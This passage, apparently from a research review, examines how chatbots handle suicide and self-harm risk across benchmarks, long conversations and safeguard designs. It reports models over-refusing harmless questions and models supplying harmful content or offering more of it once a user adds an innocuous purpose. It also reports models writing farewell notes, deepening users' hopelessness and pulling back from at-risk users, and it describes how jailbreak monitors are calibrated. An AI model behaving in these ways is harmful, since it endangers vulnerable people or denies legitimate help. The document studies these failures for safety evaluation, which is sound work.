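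The standard for failure also changed. An LLM judge (a language model that grades replies against written criteria) checked whether each reply contained enough information to answer the user's original question. Claude's academic overview from 2025 might have passed under this standard.

The percentages also count replies rather than conversations, which makes the results look better than they are. The rate per conversation matters more for a user, since one dangerous answer is enough to cause harm. GPT-5.2's 98.9% in the suicide scenario means that 12 of 1,100 replies were unsafe, in a test of 100 conversations with 11 replies each. If every unsafe reply fell in a different conversation, 12% of the conversations contained one. If they fell in as few conversations as possible, 2% did.

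### One added sentence

A second test in the same paper gave much more worrying results. It used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that tests chatbots by posing as teenagers. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes an earlier test in which CCDH researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, sent ChatGPT 20 set prompts as each one, and received harmful advice about half the time.

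Stamatis and colleagues took 30 CCDH prompts, ten of them about self-harm and suicide, and ran each 100 times per model. They then repeated the test with one added sentence that gave an innocuous purpose. The judge marked a reply as harmful if it contained information or encouragement that could enable the behaviour, or if it made the behaviour seem positive or normal. It also recorded whether the chatbot offered to produce more material. These are the results for the self-harm and suicide prompts:

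| Model | Harmful replies, no purpose given | Harmful replies, purpose added | Offers of more material, no purpose given | Offers of more material, purpose added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% | 7.0% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 8.3% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% | 44% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% | 20% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% | 90% | 23% |
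| Ash | 0.4% | 10% | 1.3% | 16% |

The extra sentence more than quadrupled Kimi K2's harmful replies but slightly reduced GPT-5.2's, perhaps because GPT-5.2 treated the sudden explanation as suspicious, though the paper doesn't test this. Even Ash, the safest of the seven, went from almost never failing to failing one time in ten.

Stating a new purpose barely changed GPT-5's rate of harmful replies, but the model offered to produce more material 88% of the time, up from 20%. The purpose had changed how the model handled the conversation, and the next exchange might have gone worse. A tester who recorded only the rate of harmful replies would have concluded that the purpose had no effect.

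These figures come from standalone CCDH prompts, with no earlier conversation in which the user had disclosed a risk, so they don't show how chatbots respond to persistent intent. Without such a disclosure, it isn't always a mistake to tell more to someone who gives a sensible reason for asking. The paper's methods describe the extra sentence as a follow-up message, but a note to the results describes it as an addition to the original prompt. Only a follow-up would test whether a chatbot abandons its first answer. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, though the comparison left out every system's banners and separate classifiers.

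### What a saturated test can tell you

Researchers call a test saturated when nearly every system gets nearly full marks. The replication of Schoene and Canca's scripts is saturated, and so is SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests that Stamatis and colleagues also ran. GPT-5.1 passed all 2,000 of its attempts at the SimpleSafetyTests section on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

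Yet the same model gave harmful replies to 44% of the CCDH self-harm prompts before anyone added a purpose. Different definitions of harm account for some of that gap, and so do the prompts, since many people would hesitate over a request that isn't plainly dangerous. Stamatis and colleagues found another weakness using the 30 questions from the RAND study described in the first section. GPT-5.1 almost never gave a direct answer to five of the six questions that clinicians had rated very high risk, but it answered the sixth 81% of the time, a failure that an average over the whole test could easily hide.

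A saturated test is still worth keeping as a minimum standard, because a model that started failing it would have a serious problem. But it can't rank the models that pass or show that they would withstand a framing it doesn't contain. This matters especially for published scripts, since developers can fix the exact cases their models failed.

Better safeguards on one subject don't necessarily extend to related ones. Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reported in 2026 that chatbots had gained more safeguards around suicide and self-harm over the previous year. But eight popular chatbots gave researchers at Northeastern University detailed harmful information about eating disorders, substance use and other conditions after very little prompting, even when the fictional user was a minor. If developers had taught the models to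 keep a user's vulnerability in mind in later requests, whatever the subject, the improvement would probably have been more even.

Finished products still have this weakness. For a November 2026 report called *Safety Not Found*, CCDH tested ChatGPT on accounts for simulated children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the rate of harmful responses as 41%, rising to 82% with simple bypass techniques. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) describes these techniques as disguising the risky prompts, which is a broader category than reframing. The figures also cover eating disorders as well as self-harm, so they can't be compared with those in the table above. CCDH campaigns against the companies it tests, and it chooses prompts that are likely to expose failures. Even so, the doubling is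 hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores on the older scripts.

### When the request is a task

The broadest evidence on what newer models still get wrong comes from an evaluation published in August 2026 by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. The evaluation covered 77 model variants from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations, totalling over a million messages, between these models and 157 invented users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce designed many of the users as difficult edge cases. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulations more realistic.

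Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are exploratory, meaning that Transluce noticed them during the work and experts are less sure how they affect people at risk.

Transluce tested well-understood behaviours and found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. These models also connected users to human support far more often than older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did. They reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

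Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, which Transluce calls a grey area. In the few remaining cases where a model helped someone prepare for death, it often helped write farewell notes to loved ones. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that most of the models too readily took on tasks like these, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. CCDH found the same failure in ChatGPT, which wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

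Chatbots increasingly give support and harmful content in the same reply. According to Axios, a model may urge the user to seek help and then supply what they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which more often produced the harmful content without expressing any concern. But it also means that a model can recognise distress, or at least produce the words that usually go with recognising it, without this affecting the rest of the answer.

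Apart from the crisis banners, Transluce found that chatbot apps were not generally safer than the same models reached through a programming interface. That makes it less likely that testing outside the app fully explains GPT-4o's perfect-looking scores. But Transluce couldn't check GPT-4o inside ChatGPT, where the 2025 failures happened, because OpenAI no longer offered it there.

### Should a disclosure lock the safeguard?

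Schoene and Canca argue that once a user discloses an imminent and serious intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot should switch to "child-proof" safety protocols that take much more effort to get around. Part of their argument is that suicidal acts can be impulsive, so anything that slows the step from thought to action gives the danger a chance to pass. A chatbot that answers a refused request as soon as the user mentions coursework provides hardly any delay.

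The usual objection to refusing such requests is that writers, researchers and bereaved people ask similar questions. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, a co-author of the RAND study, imagines risk-averse lawyers telling a chatbot to refuse any question containing the word "suicide". "And that's not what we want," he says in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*.

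But this objection is stronger against a blanket refusal than against a lock that only a disclosure can trigger. A novelist who has said nothing about their own risk would never trigger it. The hard cases are people who belong to both groups, such as a bereaved mother who has had suicidal thoughts herself, or a writer working on a memoir of an attempt. Detection errors add more hard cases. If the safeguard had the 67% precision of the invented example in the first section, a third of its locks would affect people who weren't at risk, and they couldn't lift the lock by explaining themselves.

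Schoene and Canca describe another difficulty with their own proposal as a cheat code. Someone who wants dangerous information can leave out their intent and give an innocent reason from the start. This could be worse than a loophole, because people who learn that disclosing their intent gets them refused have a reason to hide it, and the product then loses its clearest warning.

How much this matters depends on what the lock blocks. If every later reply is just a helpline number, users will notice quickly and tell each other. If the chatbot keeps answering ordinary questions and withholds only dangerous details, an honest user loses very little. A lock that a careful user can avoid may also still protect someone who discloses first and thinks of a pretext afterwards, which seems a likely order in a crisis.

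The results for Ash show that broad caution can leave harmless questions without a direct answer. On the RAND questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, which are mostly requests for statistics, Ash gave a direct answer about 5% of the time, while all three GPT-5 models always did. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25 of 100 runs and GPT-5 in 93. Stamatis and colleagues point out that directness isn't a measure of safety, and a mental health product might reasonably ask first why the person wants to know. Ash did answer 93% of the time when the user said they were having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. Still, a general-purpose chatbot that behaved like this after every disclosure would fail many people who had asked for something harmless or useful.

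Once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, there is a strong case for the chatbot to refuse details about methods for the rest of the conversation, whatever new purpose the user gives. A researcher who needs those details can look elsewhere. The case for withholding nearly everything else is weak, so statistics, warning signs, advice on grief and ways to find help should stay available.

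Farewell notes and fiction don't fit this division, because there is no dangerous fact to withhold. A terminally ill parent may want help with a letter to their children. A suicidal person may be able to talk about their feelings only by writing a story, and a flat refusal could stop them. But a polished goodbye letter may bring a person closer to an attempt. If the user has already disclosed intent, the chatbot shouldn't write the letter, but it should explain why the request is concerning and ask directly about suicide. The right response to fiction is much less clear, which is presumably why Transluce put it among the exploratory behaviours.

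### What should unlock it?

A new purpose can't be enough to lift the lock, since the lock exists to resist new purposes. An explicit retraction is better evidence, and Schoene and Canca stress that their test user never made one. But a retraction is easy to type, and as the previous section noted, many people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. A reasonable compromise would be for the chatbot to change its tone after a retraction but keep withholding details about methods. A user it had misread would then lose very little.

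The lock could also expire after a set time. If it ends with the conversation, the user can escape it by starting a new conversation. A chatbot with memory could carry the disclosure over, but then a single disclosure in March might still restrict the user in October, and the company would have to keep a record of it. Schoene and Canca ask what should lift the lock in models with memory but don't settle on an answer.

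They suggest credentials as one way to give users different access, so that a verified suicide researcher could use functions the public can't. This wouldn't help the novelist or the bereaved mother, who have no credentials to show. Credentials also don't show a person's state of mind, since a doctor or researcher can be in crisis like anyone else. They make more sense for a separate research tool than for overriding a disclosure mid-conversation.

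None of these studies compares a chatbot that locks with one that doesn't, so they don't show how many people would stop disclosing. It is much easier to check whether a disclosure has any lasting effect. A tester can send the same reframed request in two conversations, only one of which contains an earlier statement of intent. If the replies are equally forthcoming, the chatbot isn't using what the user told it.

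## What goes wrong over a long conversation?

Most of the tests described so far use only a handful of messages, but real conversations can be far longer. Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT lasted months and included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026).

A long conversation can go wrong in four ways. The signs of risk may be too faint in any single message to be detected. A clear disclosure may lose its influence on later replies, or drop out of the text the model reads. The chatbot may agree more and more with the user's bleakest thoughts, or it may pull back from the user as the signs of risk mount. These failures need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse.

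### Faint signs that add up

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users are at risk and 99% aren't, so the odds that a user is at risk are 1 to 99. One user sends five messages, each three times as likely to come from someone at risk as from someone who isn't. One message mentions sleeping badly, and another mentions a cancelled trip with friends. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, each one triples the odds. The probability that the user is at risk rises to about 3% after one message, 8% after two, 21% after three, 45% after four, and 71% after five, when the odds are 243 to 99.

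A safeguard that scores each message separately estimates a 3% risk for each of the five messages, so with a threshold of 20% it never raises an alarm. A safeguard that combines the evidence across messages raises one at the third message. Lowering the per-message threshold to just under 3% would catch this user, but about 97 in every 100 alarms on such messages would be false.

Adding up evidence causes false alarms too, because a long conversation gives someone who isn't at risk more chances to seem at risk. Suppose hints of risk appear in 30% of messages from people at risk and 10% of everyone else's, and the alarm goes off at the fifth hint. It would go off in about one in 600 harmless ten-message conversations, but in 57% of harmless fifty-message conversations.

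One remedy, counting ordinary messages as evidence of safety, can make the estimated risk too low. With these numbers, each message without a hint multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so ten ordinary messages would bring the user with five hints down from 71% to 17%. But someone in danger who asks for help with ten maths problems is no safer than before. The calculation treats the ten messages as separate pieces of evidence, although together they show little more than that the user wants help with maths.

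Hints overlap in the same way. If all five messages concern the same bad week, the true probability may be closer to 3% than to 71%. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) provides some evidence of this overlap from 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations. When a detector found a risk factor in one reply, it tended to find the same factor in the next, and different factors tended to appear together. Those detections were in the chatbot's replies, but a user's messages probably cluster too.

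Messages can also mean more together than separately, as with the disclosure and the later mention of an essay in the previous section. A detector has to read such messages together, because the later one barely changes the result when separate scores are multiplied.

It is less clear how much the surrounding conversation helps. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 13,312 segments of Chinese group chats about suicide and had language models sort them into six levels of risk. GPT-5's F1 score was 72.0% with the whole segment and 69.2% with only the suspicious message. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also dropped by three points. These drops are small, but the researchers had built every segment around a message containing a known warning word or phrase, so even the isolated message held a clue, unlike any single message in the example of the five hints. The chats were also between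 people, who may write differently when talking to a chatbot.

### When an early disclosure loses its influence

A language model bases each reply on the text in its context window, which limits how much it can process at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the product must drop or shorten part of it, usually the oldest messages. These may include a user's early disclosure of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

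A disclosure that still fits in the model's context window can lose influence too. Researchers call the decline in a model's performance as its input grows "context rot". Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns (a turn is one user message and its reply) than in a single turn. They also note that Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions in 2023 after finding that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

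A tester can tell the two problems apart by placing the same disclosure at the start of several conversations and adding different amounts of neutral talk before a risky request. If the replies get gradually worse while the disclosure is still in the context window, the disclosure's influence is fading. If the replies change suddenly at the length where the product cuts old messages, the model has probably stopped receiving the disclosure.

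OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. That October, it published a test of suicide and self-harm conversations lasting up to 40 turns, which is long for a test but a small fraction of 3,000 messages. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. The Decoder reported that OpenAI put the updated model's reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations.

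OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes in May. The company had trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that emerge over a conversation. It had also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a separate model and carried from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. This partly answers the previous section's question of how long a disclosure should restrict a user, though the announcement doesn't give the time limit.

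OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. When the signs of risk were spread across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39%. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, which could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as at risk because of something they never said.

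### How agreement builds

Warmth and validation help many users, but they can also deepen a depressed person's hopelessness. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes how this happens. A user expresses hopelessness and self-blame, and the chatbot replies that withdrawing from other people is understandable. The user feels understood, withdraws further and returns with a bleaker message, which the chatbot validates again. Each of the chatbot's replies might pass if tested individually.

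Weilnhammer and colleagues test for such loops with their system, SIM-VAIL. A language model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or play down a symptom. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An LLM judge scored every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of risk, including encouraging or failing to challenge suicidal thinking, excessive agreement, and fostering dependence on the chatbot.

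Scores for concerning behaviour generally rose as conversations went on. The rise was steep for simulated mania and psychosis and more gradual for depression, so a short test would be especially likely to miss it with depressed users. Some conversations went wrong early and stayed that way, while others recovered. When depressed users presented their suffering as meaningful or admirable, the chatbots did more to enable self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok, but all nine models tested are now at least a year old.

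The rising scores don't prove that length itself weakens a chatbot's safeguards, because the model playing the user was trying to draw out bad replies and the later turns may have been harder. In a follow-up experiment, replacing a single concerning reply early in an interaction made the later exchanges safer, according to the University of Oxford, which announced the study's publication in *Nature Medicine*. The chatbot's own replies therefore contribute to the loop. The university warns against reading the results as rates of concerning replies in ordinary use, since SIM-VAIL deliberately puts chatbots under stress.

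Agreement is most dangerous once a user has started to plan. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots separately at two stages of a crisis. In the ideation stage, the simulated user has suicidal thoughts but no specific plan, and in the planning stage, the user describes one. The team, mostly from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, wrote six simulated users aged 13 to 68 and ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the chatbots' public interfaces.

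The test covered four general-purpose chatbots and two companion apps designed for friendship or romance. The team tried three characters on Character.AI, one of the companion apps. An LLM judge flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, from giving dangerous information to discouraging contact with other people, and could flag several in one reply.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average flags per conversation, ideation | Average flags per conversation, planning |
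|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, "Bully" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, "Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | Under 2 | Under 2 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini were safer when the danger was explicit. The share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% at ideation to 10% at planning, but Grok's rose from 65% to 100%, and Replika's average number of flags tripled.

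At the planning stage, the companion apps shamed users much less but validated their harmful beliefs more. They also did more to glorify suicide and move users towards it. They referred users to crisis help in 17.9% of planning conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general-purpose chatbots. Liao and colleagues report that whether a companion app recognised the crisis made no difference to how safely it behaved. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still did badly.

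In one conversation with the "Friend" character, the user had disclosed signs of planning by turn 8, but Character.AI's content filter didn't interrupt until turn 18. At turn 19 the chatbot went back to harmful replies. A filter offers very little protection if it blocks one message and then lets the conversation continue unchanged.

The gap between the companion apps and the safest chatbots is too large to dismiss as noise, but smaller differences deserve caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated the conversations and might favour GPT-5.5. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not its ratings. The two stages were also separate conversations, so the increases show how chatbots respond to greater danger, not how they change between the first turn and the twentieth.

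### When the chatbot pulls back

A chatbot can also become more distant as it learns more about a user's risk. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, measured this in the open model OLMo-2-32b. They took seven risk factors, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and a stressful life event, from a review of 50 years of research and wrote a statement for each. They then put the statements in a random order for each of five fictional clients.

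Forty-three clinicians and trainees played the clients, rephrasing each statement in their own words. After each reply, they marked which of the five behaviours on the first section's checklist it contained. Across 829 replies, OLMo-2 nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help, but it invited the client to keep talking only 14% of the time. When the client disclosed past non-suicidal self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came in the first message.

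The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly as the conversation went on, so a failure to notice the danger can't explain the withdrawal. A test that measured only whether the model recognized the risk would have shown it improving.

Each message added exactly one risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of more risk from the effect of a longer conversation. OLMo-2 might invite less dialogue by the seventh message of any conversation, even one with no risk factors. Comparing these conversations with neutral ones of the same length would separate the two effects. The result also comes from a single model, released in 2025 and roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini.

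In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible cause, based on how other models respond to a single disclosure of suicidal thoughts. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide, and found a pattern associated with refusal. The same pattern helped predict when a model would refuse to engage with someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Training a model to reject dangerous requests may also teach it to turn away people who only want to talk.

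Suppressing this pattern in two small models made them engage more, but it didn't reliably make their replies safer and sometimes made them riskier. Giving models a response protocol written with clinicians worked better, reducing both refusals and risky replies across the eight models tested. The protocol told the model how to acknowledge the disclosure, check the user's immediate safety and help them find support.

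Some chatbots are designed to end the conversation when suicide comes up. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist leaving the room when the conversation gets difficult. They cite research linking early or imposed endings in psychotherapy with worse outcomes, and evidence that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt a caller's recovery. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, but it is a good reason to test how a chatbot ends a conversation as well as whether it refuses.

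### Detecting risk across the whole conversation

A safeguard that reads the whole conversation can avoid some of these failures. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the company Sword Health. A small classifier reads each new message together with everything before it, and a reasoning model checks the messages that the classifier flags. If the reasoning model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot clinical instructions for its next reply, so the conversation continues.

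Five psychologists labelled simulated conversations in which users were safe, at risk of self-harm or a danger to others. The system caught 92% of the risky conversations, but only 57% of the individual turns that the psychologists had marked as risky. It raised its first alarm at the same turn as the psychologists in 55% of risky conversations and later than they did in 35%. It raised no alarm in most of the rest. When more than one psychologist saw risk in a conversation, even they placed its start at the same turn only 61% of the time.

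The instructions made a large difference to the replies. Based on the psychologists' ratings, the estimated probability that GPT-5-chat would respond appropriately was 63% without the system and 88% with it. However, the conversations were synthetic, and only 47 of the 400 used to measure detection had 19 turns or more, so they provide little evidence about conversations that last for months.

A monitor can have high recall over whole conversations and still raise the alarm too late, after the chatbot has given a dangerous reply. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) takes this timing into account when setting the alarm threshold. The system calculates a safety score at every turn and stops the conversation when the score falls to the threshold, λ. The developer chooses γ, the share of attacks that the system must stop before a dangerous reply.

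To set the threshold λ, the developer collects n conversations in which someone attacks the model and labels the last turn in each at which stopping would still be soon enough. Conf-Guard then finds the least strict threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of these conversations by that turn. With 60 conversations and a target γ of 90%, 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so it must stop 55 in time. The probability of stopping a new attack in time is then at least 90%. Using n + 1 instead of n allows for the uncertainty of a limited sample.

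This calculation avoids the main problem with multiplying odds because it doesn't require the messages within a conversation to be independent. It does require whole conversations to be exchangeable, which means the new conversation must be like a random draw from the same source as the calibration set. The developer must also choose the scoring method without using the calibration conversations. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the system on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

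The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a system that stopped every conversation immediately would satisfy it. The system's usefulness depends on the score. At a threshold that halted 5% of harmless conversations, the best version let through 3.8% of attacks in one set of AI-written conversations, but 19.8% in a set based on attacks by human testers.

Calibrating over a whole conversation doesn't by itself combine the evidence from its turns. Most of the scores Zhang and colleagues used depend only on the latest exchange, so five faint hints could each still pass. Giving a classifier the earlier turns didn't necessarily help. With the same 5% limit on false alarms, Llama Guard 3 missed more attacks with the history than without it in five of the six datasets. In one of them, its miss rate rose from 23% to 61%.

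Zhang and colleagues tested Conf-Guard on jailbreaks and left other uses to future work, so its results don't show how well it would detect self-harm risk. Calibrating it for that purpose would take conversations that resemble those of people in crisis, and conversations with hired attackers are a poor substitute. Each conversation would also need a deadline for detecting the risk, which is hard to set when psychologists disagree about where risk begins. Even with both, the guarantee would be an average over all conversations. A system that caught 90% of cases overall could still catch far fewer of the teenagers who only hinted at self-harm than of the people who spoke about it plainly.

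Its response would have to change as well, from ending the conversation to improving the next reply or alerting another person.

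## Who or what should play the user in a test?

Real conversations with people in crisis are scarce and private, and it would be unethical to try an untested chatbot on someone in crisis, so testers need a substitute. They can send a fixed script, ask a clinician to play the user, instruct a language model to play the user, have a program search for the conversation that goes worst, or replay messages that a real person wrote to another chatbot. The table roughly compares these options.

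| Method | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Wording can be good, but the user never reacts | Very low | Very high | Failures that depend on the user's response |
| Clinician in role | Probably the best of the invented users | High for every conversation | Low | Rare failures and very long conversations |
| Simulated user | Mixed | Moderate | The persona repeats but the wording varies | Terse, messy or guarded users |
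| Automated search | Mixed | Moderate to high | Low | How often a failure happens in ordinary use |
| Replayed conversation | Real wording, but the user never reacts | High to collect, low to rerun | High if others can get the data | What the person would have said next |

### Scripts and clinicians

Scripts are fair because every chatbot gets the same messages, and they cost almost nothing to rerun. But a script can't adapt to whether a chatbot's reply comforts or hurts the user. This weakness also affected the rerun of Schoene and Canca's scripts.

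A clinician playing the user can react to what the chatbot says. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays for a suicide benchmark by Mpathic, a Seattle company. Each role play lasted 10 to 15 turns, and the scenarios included explicit and subtle signs of risk. Trained clinicians scored the chatbots' replies, according to a company press release carried by WBOC.

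The six models that Mpathic tested generally handled explicit risk better than subtle risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 did especially well at avoiding harmful replies. Even so, GeekWire reports a conversation in which one of the models gave dangerous information to a user with suicidal thoughts. Mpathic has relevant expertise but also a commercial interest, because AI companies pay it to improve how their models handle such conversations.

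Clinicians' time limits how many conversations this method can cover. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that role play also can't show harm that builds up and appears after the conversation ends, because someone playing a patient doesn't become more hopeless over several weeks of bad advice. The paper adds that research on role-played patients in clinical training has never shown that such sessions can predict this kind of harm.

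### VERA-MH, step by step

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. It uses one language model to play the user and another to judge the conversation. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERA-MH* that they rejected scripts because a real conversation depends on what the chatbot says, and human role players because of the expense, the difficulty of testing at scale and the ethical questions.

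The test starts with a persona, a description of the person the model should play. The test has 100 personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The no-risk personas are used to check whether a chatbot raises false alarms. Each persona also has an age, a history, a degree of social isolation and a tendency to disclose more or less. The developers assigned these characteristics at random, used language models to draft biographical details and opening phrases, and had clinicians check the results. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the model to make stereotyped portrayals less likely.

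A language model then plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. It makes up its messages as it goes, so the wording differs in every run. The test covers only the text of the chatbot's replies, not banners or alerts to other people. Nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

Next, an LLM judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. They cover five areas: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. Within each area, the questions run from the most serious failure to the least. At the first "yes", which indicates a failure, the judge rates the chatbot "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal" in that area and moves to the next. A chatbot earns "best practice" only if every answer in the area is "no". A fourth rating, "not relevant", covers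 conversations without risk. The developer can see which question the chatbot failed but, by default, can't see whether it would also have failed the later ones.

Finally, the program counts the ratings for each area. It reports "not relevant" as a share of all conversations and the other three ratings as shares of the rest. Suppose an area is not relevant in 20 of 200 conversations, and the chatbot gets the worst rating in 45 of the remaining 180. The program would report 10% not relevant and 25% high potential for harm. The full result is a grid of 20 numbers, which is hard to turn into a ranking but doesn't hide a dangerous weakness in an average.

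Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that evaluating one provider with two models as users and two as judges costs about $220, which is cheap enough to repeat for every new version. However, the personas are public, so a developer could tune a chatbot to them, even though the conversations change.

### How well did the simulated users follow their instructions?

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of VERA-MH, which had only ten personas, all adults, against clinicians' ratings. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation, using the same questions as the LLM judge.

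On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating, and three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. This is good agreement for such a difficult subject, though all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the questions.

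But the clinicians and the judge were reading the same artificial conversations, so they could agree perfectly about how a chatbot treated a user even if that user did not resemble any real person. Bentley and colleagues therefore also asked the clinicians about the users, and excluded the answers of one clinician who had helped write the personas.

The median realism rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4 for how the users presented as people with mental health concerns and 3 for how they communicated. The clinicians' estimate of suicide risk matched the persona's instructions in 72% of ratings. In the rest, they nearly always saw less risk than the researchers had intended.

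Disclosure was a much bigger problem. The personas were instructed to show low, moderate or high disclosure, but the clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time, little better than the one-third expected from picking levels at random. A developer who looked only at personas instructed to disclose little, where risk should be hardest to detect, would have included many that disclosed a good deal.

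Most of the mismatches were by only one level. The developers have since replaced the ten personas with the current 100 and given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, which seems to make them less repetitive. A simple safeguard would be to have someone who hasn't seen the instructions judge how much the user disclosed in each conversation. Testers could then sort the conversations by that judgment and discard or rerun the ones that missed their target.

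### Simulated patients who get better or worse

Steenstra and colleagues tried to make the chatbot's replies affect the simulated patient. Each patient is rated from 1 to 5 on ten states, such as hopelessness and the feeling of being a burden. A language model interprets each reply from the patient's point of view, updates the ratings, records a reason and chooses a way of coping before writing the patient's next message. Between weekly sessions, the model writes an account of the patient's week, which can include a relapse, self-harm or suicide.

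The team simulated 15 patients with alcohol use disorder, based on survey research about the forms the disorder takes. The patients took part in 369 sessions under six conditions, including ChatGPT, Character.AI, a deliberately harmful chatbot and a self-help booklet. Every patient who used the harmful chatbot dropped out after the first session, so the simulation can detect at least blatant malpractice.

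The most useful output is the record of how each reply affected the patient. In some sessions, the chatbot kept reflecting the patient's despair without offering another perspective. These replies looked kind, but the model playing one patient noted in its log that they felt validating and also confirmed the patient's hopelessness. A tester who read only the replies could easily have missed the second effect.

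However, a language model chose the number that represents each simulated patient's hopelessness. To check the ratings, the researchers told the model each patient's starting values and asked it to fill in clinical questionnaires as that patient. The answers for hopelessness correlated almost perfectly with the assigned values (0.97). This shows that the model could portray a given level of hopelessness, but not that a real person's hopelessness would rise or fall in the same way after the same reply. A simulated suicide also isn't a forecast of a real one. The method solves the problem with human role players only to the extent that the model predicts people's reactions accurately.

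### Searching for the conversation that fails

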